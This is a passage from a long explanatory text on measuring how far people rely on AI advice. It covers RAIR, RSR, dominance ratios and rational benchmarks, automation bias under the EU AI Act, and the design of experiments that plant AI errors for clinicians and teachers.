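Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that leave out the cases where the person and the AI agree at the start. In those cases, nobody can tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The first measure is relative AI reliance:

*RAIR* = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right = 20/23 = 0.87.

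The second is relative self-reliance:

*RSR* = own right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right = 2/8 = 0.25.

So the person took good advice 87% of the time and resisted bad advice 25% of the time. Judging reliance takes both figures, because a person who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who ignores it has the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only which features had influenced the AI, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. RAIR alone would have made the examples look like an improvement.

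The two measures are easier to compare if RSR is subtracted from 1. An RSR of 0.25 means that the person gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 75% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong. In the hundred cases, the same person switched in 87% of the disagreements where the AI was right. The gap is only 12 percentage points, so the person did not tell good advice from bad very well.

The same comparison suggests a different interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged 16 hotel reviews each. When the AI gave no explanations, participants had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. The researchers concluded that people could recognise wrong advice quite well but relied on the AI too little. But an RSR of 72% means that participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong answer for right advice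 (30%). They seem to have been generally reluctant to switch, rather than good at spotting errors.

A second group saw the words that had influenced the AI's answer highlighted in the text. Their RAIR was higher, at 39%, and their RSR was about the same, at 69%. The difference in RAIR was at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). This is some evidence that highlighting helped people tell good advice from bad, though their rate of switching to correct advice was still only about 8 percentage points higher than their rate of switching to incorrect advice.

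Whether the participants relied too little also depends on the standard used. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants without explanations were right 55.5% of the time on their own. If they couldn't tell good advice from bad, their best policy on these reviews was never to switch to the AI's answer, because switching slightly lowered their accuracy on average. A RAIR of 30% is too high by that standard, though it is low compared with the ideal of 100%. The participants could not have known that never switching was the best policy, since nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

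Schemmer and colleagues call a score of 1 on both measures a theoretical goal, because people cannot detect random errors. By their test, reliance is appropriate if the person with the AI does better than either does alone. The person in the hundred-case example fails this test, with 84 right answers to the AI's 85. The participants in the experiment also failed it.

### Measuring how far the advice moves people

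The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023, concerns how often a tool changes people's minds and whether the changes are for the better. Its two basic measures are

*dominance strength* = answers changed ÷ recommendations given = 26/100 = 0.26

*dominance orientation* = (changes to right − changes to wrong) ÷ all changes = (20 − 6)/26 = 0.54.

Orientation runs from −1, when every change is for the worse, to +1, when every change is for the better. The view's labels are confusing because "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to a right one, which is not overreliance in any ordinary sense.

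*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) extends this view with two odds ratios. The automation bias ratio compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. In the hundred cases, this is (6/94) ÷ (2/98), or 3.1. The self-anchoring ratio compares the odds of rejecting right advice with the odds of switching to it, which gives (3/97) ÷ (20/80), or 0.12. On these figures, the person defers too readily and is hardly stubborn.

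Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios to RAIR and RSR partly because they use all 100 cases, which should make the estimates more certain. That gain is doubtful because only eight cases combined a right first answer with wrong advice, and the other 92 provide no evidence of how the person handles that conflict. They also state that the automation bias ratio equals 1 when RSR is 0, but their formula gives 1 when RSR is 0.5. At that point people give up half of their right answers after wrong advice, so requiring a ratio below 1 is a lenient test.

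They also propose a single score for appropriate reliance that again includes the cases of agreement. Agreement counts toward the score if the person becomes more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. In the hundred cases, this score could range from 0.22 to 0.91, depending on how the person's confidence changed in the 69 cases of agreement. A person who was right and already fully confident gets no credit when the AI agrees, because their confidence cannot rise.

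When answers are numbers, researchers can measure partial movement towards the advice:

*weight of advice* = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

A builder expects a job to take 10 days, the AI predicts 20, and the builder settles on 16. The builder moved 6 of the 10 days toward the AI's prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.6. The weight is undefined if the builder's first estimate matches the AI's. With two options, a person who disagrees with the AI either switches to its answer (a weight of 1) or does not (0). People switched in 26 of the 31 disagreements, so the average weight is 0.84. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists this average as the switch fraction.

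A high or a low weight can be right, depending on how accurate the AI is compared with the builder. If they are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best estimate is halfway between their two estimates, a weight of 0.5. If the AI is far more accurate, the best weight is close to 1.

### Comparing people with the best decision available

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the outcome-based measures, which also appears in the hundred cases. The person got 84 right and would have got 85 right by always following the AI, so they seem to have relied on it too little. But they made six errors by accepting wrong advice when their own answer was right, and only three by rejecting right advice, which seems to show too much reliance.

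They solve this by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which someone goes with the AI, which is 26/31 for this person. The appropriate level is the one the ideal decision-maker would choose. A person overrelies if their level is above that and underrelies if it is below.

The framework needs four scores:

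- The rational baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the person's first answer. Here it is 85.
- The rational benchmark is the best expected score from choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the information available.
- The constrained benchmark is the best expected score for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. Guo and colleagues call it the mis-reliant rational benchmark.
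- The person's actual score is 84.

#### When nothing distinguishes the disagreements

Suppose first that the 31 disagreements all look alike. The AI is right in 23 of them, or 74%, so the ideal decision-maker follows it every time and scores 85. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 31/31. The person's level is 26/31, so they underrely on the AI, even though they accepted 13 of its 15 wrong answers.

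By this standard, an RSR of 0.25 does not indicate overreliance either. The ideal decision-maker would have an RSR of 0, because no one could keep the eight right answers without also keeping some of the 23 wrong ones.

Someone who kept their own answer in five randomly chosen disagreements would score only 82.6 on average. The person here did slightly better. This may be luck, or the person may have noticed something about the reviews that the analyst left out of the calculation.

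#### When a cue separates them

Now suppose the reviews carry a visible cue, such as whether they mention details only a guest would know, and this cue splits the disagreements into two groups. In the first group of 21, the AI is right in 19. In the second group of 10, the AI is right in 4 and the person's first answer is right in 6.

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the first group and the person's own answer in the second. That gives 62 + 19 + 6 = 87 right answers, at a reliance level of 21/31. The person behaves as before, with a reliance level of 26/31, but this is now above the appropriate level and counts as overreliance.

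Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. If the ideal decision-maker had to follow the AI in 26 disagreements, they would do so in all 21 of the first group and five of the second. They would expect 62 + 19 + 2 + 3 = 86 right answers. Both losses are expressed as a fraction of what the information is worth, which is the benchmark minus the baseline, or 87 − 85 = 2:

*reliance loss* = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (87 − 86)/2 = 0.5

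*discrimination loss* = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (86 − 84)/2 = 1.0.

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. This person followed the AI too often, but lost twice as much by following it in the wrong cases. A warning to trust the AI less would have reduced only the reliance loss, and only if the person had then rejected advice in the second group.

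When the disagreements all look alike, the benchmark equals the baseline and both formulas divide by zero. When the benchmark and baseline are close, small differences produce large losses. The figures of 0.5 and 1.0 here represent one case and two cases.

A difference of two cases can also change the verdict. If the AI had been right in six of the ten cases in the second group instead of four, always following it would again have been best, and the person would have underrelied. A hundred answers from one person are too few to establish whether that person overrelies or underrelies on the AI.

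#### What counts as a loss

The ideal level of reliance also depends on how harmful each error is, which RAIR and RSR do not account for. Suppose that the 100 cases are scans, that in every disagreement the AI reports a tumour and the doctor does not, and that missing a tumour is five times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, following the AI in the group of ten causes 6 units, from six false alarms, while ignoring it causes 20, from four missed tumours. The ideal decision-maker therefore follows the AI in all 31 disagreements, and a doctor with a reliance level of 26/31 again underrelies.

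The benchmark leaves out the time and effort that checking takes. If finding the cue takes ten minutes per review, someone may reasonably skip that step and fall short of the benchmark as a result.

#### Applying the method to real experiments

In real experiments, analysts rarely know which cues people could have used. Every review or scan is different, so analysts can't use repeated cases to calculate how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and find the best policy for each group. For the upper limit, they treat each case as if its content revealed which answer was right.

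In the hundred cases, the upper limit is 93, because at least one party was right in all but seven. Reaching this limit means following advice if and only if it is right, the same ideal as before. Guo and colleagues used the upper limit for their main analysis, though they report that grouping the cases confirmed their conclusions.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations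 might have helped more if they had shown which questions the AI tended to get wrong.

In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, because an ideal decision-maker would almost never have chosen the person's answer over the AI's. Such an experiment can test whether people defer to a more accurate AI, but it leaves them almost no room to improve on the AI by choosing well between its answers and their own.

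Campagner and colleagues object that this framework covers accepting right advice but not rejecting wrong advice. The objection seems mistaken, because an appropriate reliance level of 21/31 already implies rejecting the AI's advice in ten of the 31 cases, and rejecting it in the wrong ten counts as discrimination loss.

### What the measures show about clinicians

Campagner and colleagues applied their own measures to four studies of medical diagnosis. They report 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, although the samples they describe add up to 314 people. In each study, the clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their diagnosis.

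| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | Knee MRI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 | 314 |
| Final answers agreeing with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% | 79% |
| Answers changed after advice | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Self-anchoring ratio | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 | 2.00 |
| Appropriate reliance score | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

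The clinicians' final answers agreed with the AI 79% of the time, but they changed only 8% of their answers, so most of the agreement came before they saw the advice. Overall, when a clinician was right and the AI was wrong, the clinician switched to the AI's answer roughly once for every five times they kept their own. When the AI was right and the clinician was wrong, the clinician rejected the advice about twice as often as they took it. By these measures, underuse of the AI was more common than overreliance. About 12,000 of the decisions came from the endoscopy study, so the overall figures mostly describe that study.

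Telling the twelve radiologists in the MRI study to rely on the AI more would achieve little unless they also learned which of its answers to accept. The study looks like the worst case of underuse, since they rejected right advice about seven times as often as they switched to it, and Campagner and colleagues recommend an information campaign to show such doctors what the technology can do. But the radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI 80% of the time. If they could not tell when it was right, always following it would have gained them about one correct answer in a hundred.

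The low automation bias ratios deserve similar caution. A ratio of 0.19 means that clinicians gave up roughly one in six of the right answers that the AI contradicted. Whether that is too many depends on how good the AI's advice was in cases that looked the same to the clinicians, which the ratio does not measure.

Researchers have not agreed on which of these yardsticks to use. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Eight reported underreliance, eight the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. Ten experiments used the traditional view of reliance, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. These three views do not include the comparison with a rational decision-maker.

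The review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so those cruder measures are probably more common in the field than its counts suggest. Overreliance received more attention than underreliance. Nearly all the experiments used tasks with a fixed set of answers, but open-ended work with chatbots needs different measures.

The choice of yardstick can reverse a finding. Here is the verdict of each on the person with the hundred cases:

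| Yardstick | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 13/15 | Overrelies |
| RAIR and RSR | 0.87 and 0.25 | Overrelies far more than underrelies |
| Dominance orientation | 0.54 | Influence of the AI mostly beneficial |
| Rational benchmark, disagreements all alike | 26/31 against 31/31 | Underrelies |
| Rational benchmark, with the cue | 26/31 against 21/31 | Overrelies |

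### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the term "automation bias" without adopting any of these yardsticks. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first named in any EU law. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice.

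The Act's wording covers both "automatically relying" and "over-relying", which are different. When nothing distinguishes the AI's good advice from its bad advice and the AI is more accurate than the official, relying on it automatically produces the best results. An official who did so would show the tendency the Act warns of, but would not be underrelying by any measure and would be overrelying only by measures that use hindsight. The duty to justify a decision to the person it affects is separate from accuracy.

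Laux and Ruschemeier expect the provision to be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. For many decisions about asylum or school admission, nobody can know this. Acceptance of wrong advice, RAIR, RSR and both of Guo and colleagues' losses require a known right answer. Without one, an inspector can measure how often officials switch to the AI's answer, but can't determine whether they switch too often.

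The duty is also limited to making awareness possible, and it falls on the company that provides the system. The bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, where managers set the workload and the time allowed for each case. A provider could meet the requirement with a clear warning while users went on accepting advice as before, as the students in the flight simulation did.

The provision does not yet apply. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments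 mainly delayed the rules and changed little of substance.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards will largely determine what the provision means in practice. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in preparation. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and the organisations that use AI systems responsible. A standard could also specify what information an overseer should have and use in each case, since without that no one can say how much reliance is too much.

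## Designing an experiment with deliberate AI errors

To test for overreliance, researchers need cases in which the AI is wrong and they know the right answer. Such cases are rare in ordinary work. A radiologist whose tool errs on 2% of scans would have to read about 600 to see a dozen wrong suggestions, and might never learn which ones they were. Experimenters therefore often insert wrong advice on purpose, which lets them decide which cases go wrong and how often. But participants then work with an unusually bad tool, and the size of the measured effect depends heavily on how the experimenters set it up.

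### Advice at once or after a first answer

In a two-stage design, as with the hundred hotel reviews, people answer before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of their 22 experiments, while four showed the advice from the start, because some papers did both. The two-stage design is more common largely because RAIR and RSR require a first answer.

In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) tested 50 American physicians in two stages. The physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and answered questions about risk and treatment. They then read advice from GPT-4 and reconsidered their answers. Changed answers in such a design probably reflect the advice, but people also change their minds when asked only to reconsider. A control group that reconsiders without advice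 would show how often that happens.

Researchers can also ask people why they revised an answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) did this with radiology residents who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. When residents changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. Only residents who looked at the image again used the AI's output as a prompt to check. The residents' reasons are self-reported and may be inaccurate, as when pilots in the 1998 study "remembered" cues that had never appeared.

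The main drawback of a two-stage design is that answering first itself reduces overreliance. It was one of the forcing designs Buçinca and colleagues tested in 2021. An experiment that makes everyone answer first will probably underestimate how often people follow a tool that shows its answer immediately, as most chatbots do. Showing the advice at once is more realistic, but some of the people who give the AI's wrong answer would have given it without the advice. The experimenter needs a separate unaided group to find out how many.

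A third option is to have the same people judge the same cases twice, some weeks apart. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions*, which extends their earlier analysis of the pathology experiment on tumour-cell percentages. The experts, nearly all of them practising pathologists, judged 20 tissue images without AI, then judged them again two weeks later with the AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common type of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. They used this standard to count the 38 harmful changes.

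After two weeks, people are less likely to remember their first answer and defend it. But pathologists are also inconsistent from one day to the next. One who estimates 23% today might estimate 27% two weeks later without any AI involved, and so cross the 25% line. This may account for some of the 38 harmful changes and some of the 29 helpful ones. Counting how often experts crossed the line even though the AI had agreed with their first answer would give a rough estimate of how many.

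The full percentages contain more information than the 25% cut-off. In the researchers' statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. A separate score of how far each expert moved towards the AI also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 (*p* = 0.017), so the experts do seem to have relied on the AI more when rushed.

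The evidence that haste made the harmful changes worse is weaker. The estimates resulting from the 19 harmful changes made with the countdown were off by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4 for the 19 made without it. The estimates varied so much that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance with so few cases.

### A real AI or a simulated one

Raees and Papangelis counted 15 experiments that used a working AI and seven that simulated one. A working AI makes the kinds of mistakes that users will encounter in practice, which is why Rosbach and colleagues used one. They trained it on one collection of breast-cancer images and tested it mostly on images from other collections, as can happen when a hospital buys a tool developed elsewhere. About half of its results were very accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors in both directions.

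An AI's real errors tend to occur on hard cases, which makes the results difficult to interpret. An odd stain or a crowded image can mislead the pathologist as well as the software. People will then do badly on the cases that the AI gets wrong even if they ignore the AI.

With a simulated AI, the experimenter can assign errors to cases at random. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, had ChatGPT write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which two radiologists checked and corrected. Each case had one version in which the AI's estimate of cancer risk agreed with the radiologists' view, and another in which the estimate was 33 to 80 percentage points away from the first and came with an interpretation that matched the wrong estimate. Twenty radiology residents each received one of two survey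 forms, and each case with right advice on one form had wrong advice on the other. The residents recommended the correct next step, such as a biopsy or a routine scan in a year, in 84.0% of cases when the advice was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Both forms used the same cases, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the gap.

This control made the study somewhat less realistic. Instead of viewing an image, the residents read a written description of the findings next to a risk figure that might directly contradict it. Real contradictions are often harder to spot, because the reader first has to find the warning sign in the image.

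Experimenters can avoid part of this trade-off by altering some of a real system's output. They could also collect a tool's genuine mistakes, show them to half the participants, and show the other half corrected advice on the same cases.

### How many errors to plant, and when

A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much the schedule of errors matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the set-up. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with BI-RADS suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but there was no AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

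The table's first two columns of figures show the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The last two show what their overall accuracy would be if the AI were wrong 30% or 5% of the time and the radiologists reacted to each suggestion in the same way.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall, 30% wrong | Overall, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
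| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

For the inexperienced group, wrong suggestions lower overall accuracy by 18 points at the experiment's error rate, but would lower it by only 3 points if one suggestion in 20 were wrong. The much larger drop between the table's first two columns shows how much accuracy falls when an error occurs. It doesn't measure how often errors occur in a clinic, where Sánchez notes that they are far rarer than in the experiment.

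The radiologists might also react differently to a better tool. When 12 of 40 suggestions are wrong, they have many chances to catch an error and become wary, which may make them less likely to follow each one. With a tool that errs once in 50 cases, they may stop checking, as the attention account of complacency predicts. The experiment could therefore underestimate how often radiologists would follow a rare error.

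The ten right suggestions at the start have the opposite effect. By Laplace's rule of succession, a reader who begins with no idea of the system's accuracy and recognises that all ten are right should expect the next suggestion to be right with a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. Only 70% of the next 40 were right. The early suggestions therefore misled readers about the system's accuracy, and some of their reliance was reasonable by the rational benchmark, at least at first.

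A credibility phase, in which the AI makes no errors at first, is somewhat justified because people come to trust real tools after a run of good results. But if every participant gets the same schedule of errors, the experimenter can't tell how much this phase contributes to their reliance on the AI. To measure that, the experimenter could give half the participants errors from the start, or compare how people respond to the first few errors and the last few.

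#### Half the advice wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used a still higher rate of planted errors. It gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The other half received the recommendations unaltered. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

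The trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians saw the cases in random order, so the errors did not all come early or late.

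Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group also chose the right diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5% for the unaltered-advice group.

These averages probably understate the effect of each error because they include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the whole unadjusted difference of 11.6 points came from the other three, where it averaged about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, those who consulted it lost an average of about 33 points per flawed case.

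Three errors per person are enough to compare two groups but too few to measure an individual's overreliance precisely. A physician who sees three errors can only have a measured rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. An experimenter can instead show each participant only one wrong recommendation, so that no one learns from earlier errors that the tool is unreliable, but the experiment then needs hundreds of people.

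#### Wrong flags and missing flags

All these experiments gave participants deliberately wrong advice, which tests for commission errors. A test for omission errors needs an AI that misses a real problem. Sánchez describes a 2026 study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The comparison is stronger than Dratsch's in one respect, because the same readers examined the same cancers with and without the AI. However, the sample was small and had far more AI failures than a clinic would see.

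The mix of cases needs as much thought as the mix of errors. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand's *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), half of the mammograms showed cancer. In a large Swedish screening trial, radiologists found cancer in only five or six women per thousand. A reader who notices that half the cases are cancers has good reason to call more images suspicious, whatever the AI suggests. Readers would then miss fewer cancers, and be more easily persuaded by false AI alarms, than in a screening clinic.

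### What participants know about the AI's accuracy

Experimenters can tell participants how often the AI is right in the experiment or how often it is right in normal use, or they can tell them nothing. The choice affects how much participants can reasonably rely on the AI.

If an experimenter reports an AI's normal accuracy of 90% but then plants errors in half the cases, participants have good reason to follow the wrong advice, which the experiment then counts as automation bias. Suppose a doctor choosing between two diagnoses is 70% sure of the first, but the AI, whose mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, recommends the second. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the chance that the first diagnosis is right falls to 21%, and the doctor should switch. If the AI is right only half the time, its advice carries no information, so the chance stays at 70% and the doctor should not switch.

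Giving the true rate avoids this problem and lets the experimenter calculate a rational benchmark. But no hospital would use a tool it knew was wrong half the time, and people who know that half the advice is wrong will look for the errors. If participants are told nothing about the rate, they bring their own expectations, which the experimenter should at least measure before the task.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested the effect of information about accuracy. 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these case ratings from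 the ratings of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial cannot show which part of the information helped. The benchmark figure described ChatGPT's usual performance, so it was a poor guide to advice that was wrong half the time. The traffic light could indicate which recommendations were doubtful, and the physicians may have done better simply because it gave them a second opinion on each case. Adding a group that received only the benchmark figure would have separated the effects of the two.

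Even a neutral question can warn participants that the AI may be wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked residents to rate their confidence in the AI's estimate for every case. Median confidence was 4 out of 5 when the estimate was right and 2 when it was wrong, so the residents often noticed a problem. Radiologists aren't normally asked this after each scan at work, and the question may have prompted some of the residents' checking.

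### Who takes part

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review used novices. Novices are cheap to recruit online, and the experiments averaged 309 participants. About half of the papers acknowledged the limits of using novices, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

With novices, it can be hard to tell whether the result is automation bias. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, the user must have had evidence against the tool within reach. A person who cannot read a mammogram has no such evidence, however clear the image, and following the AI may be the best they can do. Experimenters who use novices therefore need a task that ordinary people can check for themselves.

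Specialists can check the advice, but few have time for experiments. The clinician studies described so far had between 10 and 72 participants. Collecting many judgements from each participant only partly makes up for small numbers, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports 360 readings from nine readers, who each judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it did not change. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, so the apparent immunity of the most experienced group is based on only a few people.

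In the other clinician experiments, people with more experience also relied less on the AI, to varying degrees. In the breast-imaging simulation, residents in their first three years chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases with right advice but only 45.3% with wrong advice. For malignant cases, the figures were 92.0% and 48.0%. Advanced residents barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. Yet Dratsch's very experienced radiologists scored 37 percentage points lower with wrong advice. This may be because the residents were given written findings, while the radiologists had to judge an image.

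Experienced readers know more, so they are more likely to notice wrong advice, and they may also be more willing to overrule it. In Rosbach and colleagues' data, experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI. Those who had been more confident when working alone also relied on it less, though the difference was smaller, while those who felt more confident when working with it relied on it more. To separate knowledge from willingness, an experimenter could test participants unaided on the same type of case and then compare people with equal scores.

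The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all completed the course in AI, so the results show that trained physicians can still follow wrong advice. Sánchez points out that the trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

### Comparison groups

#### No advice

Dratsch's experiment and the breast-imaging simulation both compared right advice with wrong advice, so the gap between the results combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Suppose Dratsch's inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own. Then right suggestions helped them by about 20 points and wrong ones hurt them by about 40. If they would have rated 75% correctly, the benefit was only about 5 points and the harm about 55. Adding an unaided group working on the same cases would allow the two effects to be measured separately.

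The same applies to the physicians in Pakistan. Their control group had ChatGPT's unaltered advice, so the 14-point difference is how much lower physicians scored with flawed advice than with good advice. Physicians with no AI might have scored higher or lower than the flawed-advice group.

An unaided group also lets researchers weigh the AI's errors against its benefits. Rosbach's experts came closer to the true percentage with the AI than without it, with or without the countdown, even though the AI made 38 of their judgements worse. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to show when a tool is useful to clinicians. This criticism applies especially to studies of planted errors that report only the cases where the advice was wrong.

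#### A search engine or the usual references

People who don't use AI rarely work from memory alone. They search the web, open a textbook or ask someone. To find out what AI adds, an experimenter should compare it with the resources it would replace.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison without planting errors. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases with conventional resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained little from a model that outperformed them, which suggests underuse more than overreliance, though the trial did not measure why.

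*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes an MIT Media Lab experiment in which people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or from memory. Connectivity between brain regions was strongest in the memory group, intermediate in the search group and weakest in the language-model group. Without the search group, the researchers might have attributed the whole difference to AI, when part of it comes from using any outside source.

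A live search engine is an awkward control for planted errors because the experimenter decides what the AI tells participants but not what they find on the web. Participants may find the truth, the same error or a different one. A fixed set of web pages, with the same errors planted at the same rate, would be a fairer control.

#### The same advice with a human label

People also follow wrong advice from other people. To test whether automation contributes to a mistake, an experimenter can give two groups identical advice, telling one that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a person.

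In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece a deliberately wrong grade to review. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, already marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved an 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and a 2 in the lenient version, where one was. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one.

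Each answer had a mark, so every teacher could see the evidence against the suggested grade. This makes the experiment a good test of automation bias in the strict sense, because not knowing the subject could not explain why a teacher accepted a wrong grade.

In the harsh version, teachers who thought the grade came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points away from the deserved grade, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. With statistical controls, it rises to 0.30 points, the basis for the 22% in the study's abstract. In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference.

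Teachers given a harsh grade labelled as AI advice missed the right grade by about 1.6 points, and those told the same advice came from a colleague missed it by almost 1.4. The AI label therefore accounts for only a small part of the error. Without the colleague comparison, the researchers might have attributed all of it to automation bias. The remaining error may come from anchoring on any suggested number, or from teachers' own views on how to grade. Another group given no suggested grade would help separate these explanations.

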